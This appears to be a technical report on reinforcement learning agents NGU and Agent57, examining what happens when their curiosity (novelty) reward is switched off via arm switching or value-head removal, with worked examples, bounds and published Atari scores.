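# Switching off the curiosity reward in a trained agent: what behaviour remains and what that shows

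## Background: agents trained on a task reward and a novelty reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on (a maze, a video game, a robot's surroundings) is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy, the rule that picks actions, to maximise the sum of expected rewards.

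Some agents train on two rewards at once. The extrinsic reward comes from the task itself, such as points in a game. The agent computes the intrinsic reward itself, here for reaching states that are new to it, and researchers often call this reward curiosity. Its purpose is to help the agent do better at the task. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that researchers typically train on the sum of the two rewards but measure performance on the extrinsic reward alone. It is therefore natural to want to run the trained agent with curiosity off. Never Give Up (NGU) and its successor Agent57, both built at DeepMind, include a policy for this purpose.

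### Action values, greedy choice and replay

Many actions pay off only later, so an agent needs an estimate of what an action leads to as well as what it earns at once. The action value Q(x, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state x and following a given policy from then on. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number just below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

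Q(x, a) = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

As a rule of thumb, a discount factor of γ gives an agent a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99, about 333 for 0.997, and about 10,000 for 0.9999.

An agent's critic, a neural network in the agents discussed here, estimates future reward. When it has an estimate for each available action, the greedy choice is the action with the highest estimate. NGU and Agent57 have no separate policy network. They derive the policy from the critic's estimates, so a change in those estimates can change behaviour directly.

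The critic adjusts its weights to shrink the gap between its estimate for an action and the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Both agents learn from older experience as well as recent experience. In NGU, 256 actors play separate copies of a game and send their experience, in sequences of 80 steps, to a store called a replay buffer. A single learner draws sequences from the buffer, updates the network and sends the new weights back to the actors.

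Stored experience comes from older versions of the agent, which sometimes acted at random, so learning from it has to be off-policy. In *Agent57*, DeepMind's public announcement of the agent of that name, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain off-policy learning as learning about the best actions even while performing others. An agent can therefore explore in search of novelty and still learn from that experience which actions would score highly.

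### Why add a novelty reward

An agent can learn by trial and error only if some of its trials succeed. The simplest way to explore is ε-greedy, in which the agent takes the greedy action most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. This works remarkably well where rewards are frequent. Badia and colleagues note that it can fail completely where rewards are rare, because the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of possible states.

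The standard hard case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of rooms, keys and locked doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that the game's rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. Ordinary algorithms often never find a single positive reward in games of this kind, so they have nothing to learn from.

A novelty reward gives the agent something it can earn anywhere, even where there is no task reward. In a small environment, the designer can count visits and give the agent a reward of 1/√n for returning to a state it has visited n times. In a video game almost no state recurs exactly, so the designer needs a substitute for counts. Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights on the screens the agent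 has seen. The prediction error serves as the novelty reward because it is high on screens unlike those seen before. An agent trained on this reward alone, with no access to the game score, consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Recent papers still combine a task reward with a novelty reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives a weighted sum of the two as the general form, and *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds a novelty-and-surprise term to the task reward because task rewards can be sparse or delayed. However, *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) reports that intrinsic rewards can hinder learning in an environment with dense rewards.

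Many older novelty rewards hardly need switching off, because the bonus fades as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, leaving extrinsic reward to drive learning. Badia and colleagues considered this fading a flaw, because once a state has lost its novelty the agent has no reason to return to it, even if it leads to unexplored places. They designed the novelty reward in NGU (Never Give Up) not to fade, hence the name, so a way to switch it off became necessary.

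### NGU's intrinsic reward, step by step

The first step in computing the novelty reward is to discard irrelevant detail. An embedding network compresses each screen into a short list of numbers. It is trained to predict, given two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. Anything the agent's actions don't affect is no help in this prediction, so the embedding tends to drop it.

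Badia and colleagues compared a learned embedding with an untrained one in a maze whose walls change colour at random on every step. With the learned embedding, the agent explored the maze branch by branch, backtracking at dead ends. With the untrained embedding it did not, because it could produce "new" states forever by moving back and forth between two positions.

Next comes the episodic term, which measures novelty within one episode, that is, one play of the game from start to finish. The agent keeps a memory of embedded states that starts each episode empty. At every step it looks up the ten stored states nearest to the current one and gives each a similarity K:

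K = δ / (d²/d_m² + δ)

Here d is the distance between the two embedded states, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the furthest of the ten neighbours, and δ is a small constant. An exact repeat scores 1, and a state at a typical distance scores close to 0. The sum of the ten similarities plays the part of the visit count n:

r_episodic = 1 / (√(sum of K) + c), with c = 0.001

If the memory holds four exact copies of the current state and nothing else like it, the sum is about 4 and the reward about one half. With nine copies, the reward drops to a third. Only ten neighbours enter the sum and each counts for at most 1, so the reward cannot fall below about 0.32. (The published algorithm also sets the reward to zero when the square root in the formula, plus c, exceeds 8, but with ten neighbours it never exceeds 3.2.) An agent on these settings therefore collects some intrinsic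 reward at every step it stays alive, even in the most familiar parts of the game.

The lifelong multiplier α then brings in novelty across the whole of training. NGU takes it from RND, as the prediction error on the current screen measured against the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of such errors:

α = 1 + (error − μ)/σ

r_i = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

A screen whose error is two standard deviations above average triples the episodic term. At six standard deviations, α would be 7, but the cap limits it to 5. A screen with a below-average error gets a multiplier of 1, so lifelong familiarity can remove the boost but cannot reduce the reward below the episodic term. When the multiplier is down to 1, a room the agent has entered thousands of times gives the same reward as a brand-new one if both are equally new to the current episode.

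### One combined reward and 32 arms

NGU adds the two rewards with an intrinsic weight β:

r = r_e + β r_i

For example, a state with four copies in memory and a multiplier of 3 has an intrinsic reward of about 1.5. With β = 0.3, this adds 0.45 to the game's reward on that step.

A single value of β forces a compromise between exploring and scoring, so NGU trains a family of 32 policies with different weights. The name for one member of such a family is an arm, numbered j from 0 to 31. Arm 0 has β = 0 and trains on the extrinsic reward only. Arm 31 has the largest weight, 0.3. Each arm also has its own discount factor, from 0.997 for arm 0 down to 0.99 for arm 31. Badia and colleagues explain that intrinsic reward arrives at every step and varies little, so a short horizon is good enough for it, whereas arm 0 should come as close as possible to maximising the plain undiscounted score. Their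 formulas give these values for a few of the arms:

| Arm | Intrinsic weight β | Discount factor γ | Horizon in steps, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9970 | 333 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9956 | 226 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.9946 | 186 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.9935 | 153 |
| 31 | 0.30 | 0.9900 | 100 |

The weight on the novelty reward is close to zero for arms 1 to 10 and close to the maximum for arms 20 to 31, with only arms 11 to 19 in between. Arms 0 and 31 also discount future rewards differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the novelty reward.

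In principle, two policies would be enough. Badia and colleagues used more because the most exploratory and the most score-driven policies can behave very differently, and adding policies that change gradually from one to the other makes training more efficient.

Agent57 keeps the 32 weights and extends the discount factors up to 0.9999. It also adds a meta-controller, an algorithm that picks an arm for each episode based on the arms' recent game scores. The meta-controller also picks the arm during evaluation, so Agent57's published scores do not necessarily come from arm 0.

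### What the critic estimates in each agent

NGU has a single network, Q(x, a, β_j), which takes the arm as an input and estimates the value of that arm's combined reward, although it is commonly described as holding separate values for extrinsic and intrinsic reward. For arm 31, the network outputs one number per action, the expected total of game score plus 0.3 times novelty, and does not separate the contributions of the two sources. Only arm 0's output estimates extrinsic reward alone, and it is computed with the same weights as the outputs for the other 31 arms.

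The separation arrived with Agent57. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, report that NGU's single network could be unstable and could fail to learn some of its 32 value functions even in simple environments, especially when the two rewards differed in scale and in how often they came, or when one was noisier than the other. They conjectured that one network struggles to learn a common value for rewards so different in nature. Their remedy was to split the estimate:

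Q(x, a, j) = Q_e(x, a, j) + β_j Q_i(x, a, j)

Q_e and Q_i are two networks with the same architecture but separate weights. This report calls each one a value head, meaning a critic output or a whole network that estimates future reward from only one source. Both learn from the same replayed sequences, Q_e from the extrinsic rewards and Q_i from the intrinsic ones. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of their estimates.

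On paper the split changes nothing, and the proof is short. For a fixed policy, write P for the averaging over next states and actions that the policy produces. One round of learning then sets the new Q_e to r_e + γP Q_e and the new Q_i to r_i + γP Q_i. Multiply the second equation by β and add it to the first:

new (Q_e + βQ_i) = (r_e + βr_i) + γP(Q_e + βQ_i)

This is the update a single critic would make on the combined reward. The greedy policy depends only on the sum, so it is also the same, and repeated rounds converge to the same optimal values.

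The argument holds only if both heads learn the values of the same policy, the greedy policy of the sum. If Q_e were learned for its own greedy policy and Q_i for another, P would differ between the two equations, and they could not be combined into one equation for the sum. In a curious arm, Q_e is therefore the extrinsic reward expected from behaviour chosen partly for novelty.

Using separate networks helps learning because each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which describes a later agent built on Agent57, gives the main reason for the separation as keeping the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) of the two heads from interfering with each other.

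Burda and colleagues estimated extrinsic and intrinsic values separately and added them, V = V_E + V_I, in 2018, before the idea appeared in the NGU line. They wanted to give the two rewards different discount factors and to let the intrinsic return continue after an episode ended. When both returns stopped at the end of an episode, they found that two value heads worked no better than one.

Agents also differ in how much of the network their value heads share. *When should agents explore?* (2021) describes an agent whose second head, for intrinsic value, branches off a shared network. It cautions that this head can act as an extra learning target, so training it may affect the shared layers regardless of how the agent uses its output.

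Agent57 keeps the task reward and the novelty reward apart by using two networks that share no weights with each other. Each network does share its weights across arms. The extrinsic network, Q_e, takes the arm index j as an input and serves all 32 arms, so arm 0 uses the same extrinsic network as the arms that give weight to the novelty reward.

### Why NGU trains an arm without curiosity

Badia and colleagues note that NGU's intrinsic reward does not vanish, so a policy that learned from it will always be partly driven by it. Because the exploratory behaviour is encoded in the value function itself, it "cannot be easily turned off". A single network that has learned only the combined value has no separate novelty term to delete. They therefore trained arm 0, which gives the novelty reward zero weight, alongside the other arms from the start, so that exploration can be turned off by acting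 greedily on Q(x, a, 0).

Badia and colleagues still intended curiosity to influence arm 0. They used one network for all the arms so that skills and representations from the exploratory arms would pass quickly to arm 0, even before the agent had found any extrinsic reward. By default, NGU trains each arm only on experience that the same arm collected, so this transfer happens mostly through the shared weights. When Badia and colleagues drew half of each training batch from other arms, average performance on the hard exploration games fell slightly. They concluded that the ability to act differently from arm to arm comes mostly from shared weights, not shared data.

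Two smaller details of NGU's set-up affect any test of switching off the novelty reward. The network receives the previous step's intrinsic reward as an input whichever arm is running, so at β = 0 the novelty signal no longer counts towards the total reward but is still available to the policy. Evaluation also keeps ε at 0.01, so roughly one action in a hundred is random, and even an agent that had never had a novelty reward would show a little aimless movement.

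Setting β to zero removes novelty from the reward that the running arm learned to maximise. But that arm's network weights still come from training in which most of the family was rewarded for exploring. This leaves open whether the behaviour that novelty shaped also disappears.

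## Choosing what to switch off

Setting the intrinsic weight to zero can mean two different changes to a trained agent. Agent57 scores each action as Q_e(x, a, j) + β_j Q_i(x, a, j), where j is the arm number and β_j is that arm's intrinsic weight. In an arm switch, the tester sets j to 0, and the agent runs the policy that trained with a weight of zero from the start. In head removal, the tester keeps a curious arm, such as arm 31, but sets its weight to zero. This removes the intrinsic term, so the agent takes the action with the highest Q_e(x, a, 31).

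NGU has a single network, so it allows only the arm switch. Agent57 allows both switches, but the tester has to fix the arm by hand because the meta-controller would otherwise choose it.

Other agents have a switch similar to the arm switch. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) describes an agent that trains one policy on the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, and a second policy on the extrinsic reward alone, using data the first policy collects. Turning curiosity off in that agent means running the second policy, which, like arm 0, was never trained on a novelty reward.

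### What Q_e predicts in a curious arm

The two interventions differ because both of Agent57's value heads learn the values of the same policy, which is greedy with respect to their weighted sum. The update to Q_e for arm 31 uses the next action that arm 31 would choose, not the one with the highest Q_e. Q_e(x, a, 31) is therefore the expected task reward if the agent takes action a now and then follows arm 31's curious policy.

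Each update uses rewards from more than one step ahead, through an off-policy method called Retrace. As Badia and colleagues define it, Retrace uses a stored sequence up to the first action that the arm itself would not have chosen, then replaces the rest with the network's own estimate. If some other behaviour once reached a large task reward, that episode raises arm 31's Q_e only as far as arm 31 would have chosen the same actions.

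### A worked example

A problem with two states is enough to distinguish the interventions. The discount factor is 0.9 and the intrinsic weight is 0.6, which is higher than any weight in Agent57 but keeps the numbers simple. The agent starts in state A, where "left" gives a task reward of 0.3 and ends the episode, and "right" gives no reward and leads to state B. In B, "goal" gives a task reward of 1 and "wander" gives an intrinsic reward of 2. Both actions in B end the episode.

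After training, the curious arm has these values:

| State and action | Q_e | Q_i | Q_e + 0.6 Q_i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, left | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, right | 0 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| B, goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, wander | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

The curious arm goes right and wanders, and its task return is 0. Q_e is 0 at "A, right" because going right earns no task reward if the agent then wanders.

With head removal, the agent compares only the Q_e column. In A, left has a value of 0.3 and right has a value of 0, so the agent goes left and the episode ends with a return of 0.3. Arm 0, which was trained on the task reward alone, goes right and reaches the goal, for a discounted return of 0.9.

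With the head removed, the agent misses two thirds of the available reward, even though the network has learned that the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent would go to the goal if it started in B. In A, it turns away from B because Q_e(A, right) is still the value for an agent that wanders after reaching B.

This is one step of policy improvement, in which the agent acts greedily on the values of an old policy, here the curious one. A second step would require learning Q_e again for the new policy, which chooses the goal in B. Q_e(A, right) would then rise to 0.9, and the agent would go right. In a longer chain of such choices, the correction might move back only one state per round.

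Now suppose wandering gives a task reward of 0.5 as well as the intrinsic reward of 2. The curious arm still wanders, since the combined reward is 1.7. However, Q_e(A, right) is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.3 on the left. With head removal the agent therefore goes right, then chooses the goal because it gives more task reward than wandering, and earns 0.9, the same as arm 0. The result of head removal thus depends on how much task reward the curious behaviour happened to collect.

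Reducing the weight partway can give a higher task return than removing it. In the first version of the example, suppose the tester keeps the trained heads but lowers the weight from 0.6 to 0.3. In A, going right scores 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54, which beats 0.3. In B, wandering scores 0.6, which is less than the score for going to the goal. The agent therefore earns a task return of 0.9, compared with 0 at a weight of 0.6 and 0.3 at a weight of 0. The drop in return when the weight goes from 0.3 to 0 would not show that the agent needs curiosity to do the task.

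The same problem would be severe in a test world that Badia and colleagues used, an empty 15 × 15 room with one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A sufficiently curious policy avoids the coin to visit every other square. With exact values, its Q_e would be 1 for a move onto the coin and 0 for every other move, since no other move leads this policy to the coin. After head removal, the agent would take the coin if the coin was on an adjacent square. Anywhere else, all moves would tie at 0, and small errors in the network would determine which one the agent made. The agent might then drift aimlessly, which an observer could mistake for leftover curiosity.

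### Training each head for its own best action

A designer could avoid this weakness by training each head towards its own best next action. In the first version of the example, Q_e(A, right) would then be 0.9, and the agent would find the goal at once after head removal. But the curious arm would no longer act well on the combined reward. Going right would score 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.98, which assumes the agent can take the goal and wander in the same episode. It can't do both, so the most it can get is 1.08. If going left were worth 1.5, the agent should go left, but it would go right.

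*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Russell and Zimdars (2003) with the general result that applying ordinary Q-learning to each reward separately leads to a non-optimal policy, which they showed with a counterexample. Designers have since used both separate and joint updates. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the HRA agent design acts on the sum of its heads but updates each head individually. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), like Agent57, trains every head towards the jointly chosen next action. A tester who deletes a head needs to know which update the agent used, because the deletion means something different in each case.

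### How much task reward curiosity can cost

For a curious arm that has learned its combined reward perfectly, there is a limit to how much task reward it can give up. Write V_e(c) and V_i(c) for the discounted extrinsic and intrinsic rewards that the curious policy c collects from the start state, and V_e(t) and V_i(t) for those of the best task policy t under the same discount factor. Since c is optimal for the combined reward, it does at least as well on that reward as t:

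V_e(c) + βV_i(c) ≥ V_e(t) + βV_i(t)

Rearranging gives the bound:

V_e(t) − V_e(c) ≤ β [V_i(c) − V_i(t)]

The curious arm's loss of task value is at most β times the extra intrinsic value it collects. In the first version of the example, the loss is 0.9 and the bound is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08.

With exact values, head removal cannot make the loss worse. At each state, the agent picks the action with the highest Q_e, so taking that action and then returning to the curious policy earns at least as much task reward as following the curious policy throughout. The same holds at every later state, so the agent's task return after head removal lies between the curious arm's return and the best possible return. In the example, that range is 0 to 0.9.

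The bound depends on the horizon as well as the weight. In NGU, the arm with the largest curiosity weight has β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. If this arm collects one more unit of intrinsic reward per step than the best task policy would, the extra intrinsic value is about 100 and the bound is about 30. A bound of 30 rules out nothing when the only task reward is a coin worth 1.

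The bound also does not apply exactly to Agent57, because the agent adds compressed values. Each head learns a compressed version of its value, roughly a square root, which is easier for a network to fit. Badia and colleagues found that undoing the compression before adding made no apparent difference to performance. But they conjecture that adding the compressed values makes the agent optimise some non-linear combination of the two rewards when the weight is between the extremes.

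This can break the bound. Suppose one action gives a task reward of 100, and another gives a task reward of 80 and an intrinsic reward of 50, with β = 0.3. On the plain sum, the first action scores higher, by 100 to 95. Agent57's function compresses 100 to about 9.15, 80 to 8.08 and 50 to about 6.19, so after compression the second action scores higher, by 9.94 to 9.15. The agent gives up 20 points of task reward for an intrinsic gain worth only 15 at its stated weight. Compression does not affect head removal, because it does not change which action has the highest Q_e.

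### Why approximate values void the guarantee

The claim that head removal cannot do worse depends on Q_e being exact. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) shows that if every estimate is within ε of the true value, the greedy policy can fall short of the old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). This is 200 times ε at γ = 0.99 and 20,000 times ε at γ = 0.9999. These are worst cases, but they show that even small errors can remove the guarantee.

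The second version of the example shows how this happens. The curious arm earns a task return of 0.45 by going right and wandering. Suppose the network estimates the value of going right as 0.37 instead of 0.45, and of going left as 0.38 instead of 0.3. Both errors are only 0.08, but after head removal the agent goes left and earns 0.3, which is less than it earned with curiosity on.

Head removal is also likely to rely on value estimates that training did little to make accurate. It uses the estimated values of actions that the curious arm usually rejects, and following them takes the agent into states that this arm seldom visits. Random actions during training supply some data. In Agent57, the most random of the 256 actors picks a random action 40 percent of the time, while the least random does so only about once in 4,000 steps. But a single random action shows only what one departure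 leads to, and stored experience from a curious arm is much less likely to contain a long run of task-only choices.

A poor score after head removal therefore has at least two possible explanations. The curious arm's Q_e may accurately estimate task reward for an agent that keeps wandering, or it may be inaccurate in the states the new policy reaches. A tester can distinguish these by comparing Q_e with the task reward that the unmodified curious arm collects after taking the same action. If the two agree, the first explanation is more likely.

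### Re-weighting with successor features

Head removal is a special case of a more general technique. Barreto and colleagues consider tasks that share an environment but have different rewards. They write the reward as a sum of features φ weighted by w. For a fixed policy, the successor features ψ are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy will collect. The policy's value is the sum of ψ weighted by w, so when the weights change, its value on the new task can be calculated without further learning.

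For a curious arm, the features are the two rewards, φ = (r_e, r_i), and the weights are w = (1, β). The successor features are then the two heads, (Q_e, Q_i), and head removal changes the weights to (1, 0). If the heads are exact, this gives the exact task value of the curious policy, but not of the policy the agent follows after the change. In the second version of the example, Q_e(A, right) is 0.45, but the agent earns 0.9 after the change. Badia and colleagues mention the connection with successor features in the Agent57 paper and suggest it for future research.

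Barreto and colleagues also bound the gap between the new policy and the best possible one. Without approximation error, it is at most

2 φ_max ‖w − w′‖ / (1 − γ)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list and ‖w − w′‖ is the distance between the old and new weights, here simply β. In the first version of the example this gives 2 × 2 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 24, while the true gap is 0.6. The bound from the previous section, 1.08, is much tighter because it uses the intrinsic value that the policies actually collect. Both shrink as β does, so head removal is safest on arms that were barely curious to begin with.

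Re-weighting has worked well in experiments, but under more favourable conditions than head removal offers. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a four-room world with three classes of objects, where the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, their agent earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused old policies without successor features. Barreto's agent stored successor features for many earlier policies, chose the action with the highest value under any of them, and continued to learn, whereas an agent with a head removed has only one policy and learns nothing further.

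A tester could combine the policies by choosing the action with the highest Q_e across all 32 arms. If the values were exact and the arms shared one discount factor, the combined policy would do at least as well at the task as any single arm. But Agent57's arms have different discount factors, and an arm with a longer horizon tends to have larger values because they include more future reward.

### Published runs

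Badia and colleagues report no experiment that removes a head from Agent57 while keeping the arm fixed. No one else appears to have published one either, though two other papers come close.

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) treats exploration and exploitation as separate objectives. It lists as an advantage that "exploration can be stopped at any time at no extra cost", and adds that experimenters can generate trajectories for exploitation only. This is the published claim closest to head removal. Stopping exploration may give the best task policy or only one step of improvement, depending on which policy the task values describe, as the example with states A and B shows.

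*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports the closest experiment. Its agent learns by itself to split a game's reward into components, and the experimenters let one component at a time control the agent. Under one component, the agent tended to stay at the top of the screen, which kept it alive. Under the other, it chased sharks to shoot them. A single value component can therefore produce coherent behaviour. But both components came from the game's reward, so the experiment does not show what remains when a novelty component is removed.

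### The arm switch also changes the discount

The arm switch avoids the problem with Q_e, because arm 0 learned its values for its own task-only policy. But arm 0 also has a longer horizon than the most curious arm, with γ increasing from 0.99 to 0.997 in NGU and from 0.99 to 0.9999 in Agent57.

A change in the discount factor γ alone can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can get 1 point now or 10 points after 300 steps. At γ = 0.99 the distant reward is worth about 0.5, so the agent takes the single point. At γ = 0.997 it is worth about 4.1, and at γ = 0.9999 about 9.7, so the agent goes for the distant reward. Its long journey past many rooms can look like exploration even if the longer horizon is the only cause.

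The Agent57 experiments include such a case in agents with no novelty reward. Badia and colleagues trained a version of R2D2, the agent on which NGU is based, on the game *James Bond*. It learned to clear the game and scored about 30,000. When they added a meta-controller that could choose among discount factors, the new version selected very high ones, learned to delay the end of the game, and scored about 140,000. An observer who saw an agent delay the end of a game like this after an arm switch might well attribute it to leftover curiosity.

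Agent57 offers a partial control, because several of its arms have almost no intrinsic weight but differ in discount factor. Badia and colleagues included them so that the meta-controller could adjust the horizon to each game. The values below come from the formulas in the Agent57 paper. The last column is the weight multiplied by the horizon. If the bound above held and curiosity brought an arm one extra unit of intrinsic reward per step, this product would be the most task value the arm could lose.

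| Arm | Intrinsic weight β | Discount factor γ | Horizon in steps, about | β × horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.9970 | 334 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.9985 | 645 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 0.9970 | 333 | 0.5 |

Comparing arm 0 with arm 1 isolates the effect of the discount factor almost completely. If arm 0 travels widely and arm 1 does not, the horizon is the likely reason. If both behave alike, the change from 0.997 to 0.9999 probably matters little in that game. Arm 6 is a riskier choice than its small weight suggests, because small novelty rewards add up over 10,000 steps.

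Anyone running this control should check the discount factors in the agent itself, because the paper's text and printed formula disagree. The text pairs longer horizons with smaller weights, but the formula gives arm 1 a shorter horizon than arm 6. For arms above 8, the discount factors rise in the formula but fall to 0.99 in the text.

The control is incomplete because no arm combines a weight near zero with a discount factor of 0.99. The step from 0.997 to 0.99 therefore remains uncontrolled unless the designer trains an extra arm for it. The arms may also have had different amounts of practice, because the meta-controller selects high-scoring arms more often. Agent57's actors choose an arm at random half of the time, which guarantees each arm about one episode in 64 but not an equal share. Head removal avoids both problems because the arm, its discount factor and its training history stay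 the same.

### The novelty signal remains an input

After either intervention, the agent still receives information about novelty, because the previous step's intrinsic reward remains an input. In Agent57, this input goes to both value networks, so Q_e still receives it after Q_i is deleted.

NGU's novelty reward depends on what the agent has already seen in the episode, which the current screen does not show. An agent that saw only the screen would have to predict a reward whose causes were partly hidden, so Badia and colleagues also gave the network the latest intrinsic reward and a memory of earlier inputs.

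Arm 0 can use this signal without valuing novelty. If keys tend to be in rooms that the agent has not yet searched, a low novelty signal is evidence that it should move on, and the task reward alone could train it to do so. The resulting behaviour would look like curiosity and would persist after the arm switch. It could also persist after head removal, since Q_e may assign different values to actions on new and familiar screens. To find out whether the input is responsible, a tester has to alter the signal while leaving the arm and the value heads unchanged.

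## Comparing one trained agent with curiosity on and off

Badia and colleagues, who designed NGU, published the fullest test of the arm switch. For each of 57 Atari games, they list the trained agent's score when running arm 0 (β = 0) and when running arm 31 (β = 0.3). They also list the score of R2D2 (Retrace), a version of the agent NGU builds on. It learns by the same Retrace method as NGU but never receives an intrinsic reward, so it serves as the baseline without curiosity.

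Each agent trained separately on each game for 35 billion frames, about 18 years of play at the console's 60 frames per second. A worker that shares its weights with the learner played the evaluation games. Each score is the average of three training runs with different random seeds. The comparison measures only game score.

### How to read the three scores

The difference between the agent's scores with curiosity on and off measures the effect of the switch, and comparing the score with curiosity off to that of a baseline agent that never had curiosity shows how much of curiosity's effect remains. In *Boxing*, the agent scores 3.8 with curiosity on and 99.7 with it off, and the baseline scores 100.0. Turning curiosity off therefore gains 95.9 points and leaves the agent 0.3 points short of the baseline.

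*Ice Hockey* shows why the baseline matters. The trained agent scores -4.1 in arm 0 and -0.5 with the switch in the other position, while the baseline, an agent trained without curiosity, scores 85.1. Arm 0 is 89.2 points below the baseline, but the switch changes the score by only 3.6 points, so a tester without the baseline might conclude that curiosity makes little difference to this game.

Training with curiosity can also leave useful behaviour behind. In *Pitfall!*, arm 0 scores 7.8k after a training run that included curiosity, while the baseline scores -5.2.

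Neither gap completely isolates the effect of curiosity. Arm 31 has a shorter horizon than arm 0, which also affects the comparison of on with off. Arm 0 and the baseline both use a discount factor of 0.997, but arm 0 has less training data because it learns only from its own episodes. If the 32 arms share the frames equally, arm 0 learns from about 1.1 billion, compared with 35 billion for the baseline. If the leftover is negative, this difference may account for some of it.

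The table gives the scores for a selection of games, grouped by pattern.

| Pattern | Game | Off (arm 0) | On (arm 31) | Never-curious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little change | Q*bert | 451.9k ± 82.1k | 449.0k ± 108.2k | 398.6k ± 46.4k |
| Recovery | Boxing | 99.7 ± 0.0 | 3.8 ± 1.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Recovery | Pong | 19.6 ± 0.2 | -9.7 ± 1.4 | 20.9 ± 0.0 |
| Partial recovery | Tennis | 10.2 ± 3.5 | -3.5 ± 5.7 | 24.0 ± 0.0 |
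| Partial recovery | Beam Rider | 63.6k ± 8.6k | 31.9k ± 0.6k | 103.9k ± 1.1k |
| Partial recovery | Breakout | 559.2 ± 29.0 | 387.6 ± 51.0 | 839.7 ± 6.0 |
| Little or no recovery | Double Dunk | -14.1 ± 2.4 | -21.5 ± 0.7 | 24.0 ± 0.0 |
| Little or no recovery | Robotank | 9.1 ± 0.7 | 24.9 ± 2.5 | 142.4 ± 0.8 |
| Little or no recovery | Ice Hockey | -4.1 ± 0.3 | -0.5 ± 0.2 | 85.1 ± 0.6 |
| Little or no recovery | Surround | -9.6 ± 0.2 | -7.3 ± 0.4 | 9.8 ± 0.0 |
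| Gain from exploration | Pitfall! | 7.8k ± 4.0k | 1.3k ± 0.9k | -5.2 ± 1.7 |
| Gain from exploration | Private Eye | 100.0k ± 0.4k | 65.6k ± 14.3k | 31.5k ± 5.4k |
| Reversal | Montezuma's Revenge | 10.4k ± 1.5k | 16.8k ± 6.8k | 2.3k ± 0.4k |

Turning curiosity off usually raises the score. Arm 0 outscores arm 31 in 45 of the 57 games, scores lower in 11 and ties in one. But arm 0 still scores below the never-curious baseline in 37 games, while it beats the baseline in 18 and ties with it in two. Many of these differences are small or uncertain.

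### Games where the switch changes little

On *Q\*bert*, the two arms score almost the same. Badia and colleagues suggest that all the arms converge to the score-driven policy there, whatever their weight. They add that the learning curve is almost identical to R2D2's and that this pattern is common to many games.

A separate experiment supports this reading. A version of NGU trained without any game reward scored 28.1k on *Q\*bert*, while arm 31, the most curious arm, scored 449.0k. Arm 31 must therefore have been playing largely for the game reward. Setting the intrinsic weight to zero changes little when the game reward already dominates.

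The two arms tie on *Seaquest*, but this result is much less informative. Both arms and the baseline score 1,000.0k, apparently the most the game can record, so any difference between them would not show.

### Games where turning curiosity off restores the score

*Boxing* and *Pong* are the clearest successes for the arm switch. In the Agent57 paper by Badia and colleagues, random play scores 0.1 on *Boxing*, so the curious arm's 3.8 is hardly better than random. The same network plays almost perfectly when it runs arm 0. *Krull* (127.4k, 26.7k, 131.1k) and *Assault* (34.8k, 1.9k, 36.7k) follow the same pattern.

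Badia and colleagues suggest that scores were low with curiosity on because the intrinsic reward may be completely misaligned with the goal of a game. A version of NGU with a single, curious policy did badly on *Pong*, scoring -9.4. The 32-arm version solved the problem because arm 0 could learn to play for points alone.

One way to express how well the switch works is the share of the lost score that it restores:

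share restored = (off − on) / (never-curious − on)

This measure is 99.7 percent for *Boxing* and 96 percent for *Pong*, but 50 percent for *Tennis*, 44 percent for *Beam Rider* and 38 percent for *Breakout*. It makes sense only where the baseline clearly outscores the curious arm.

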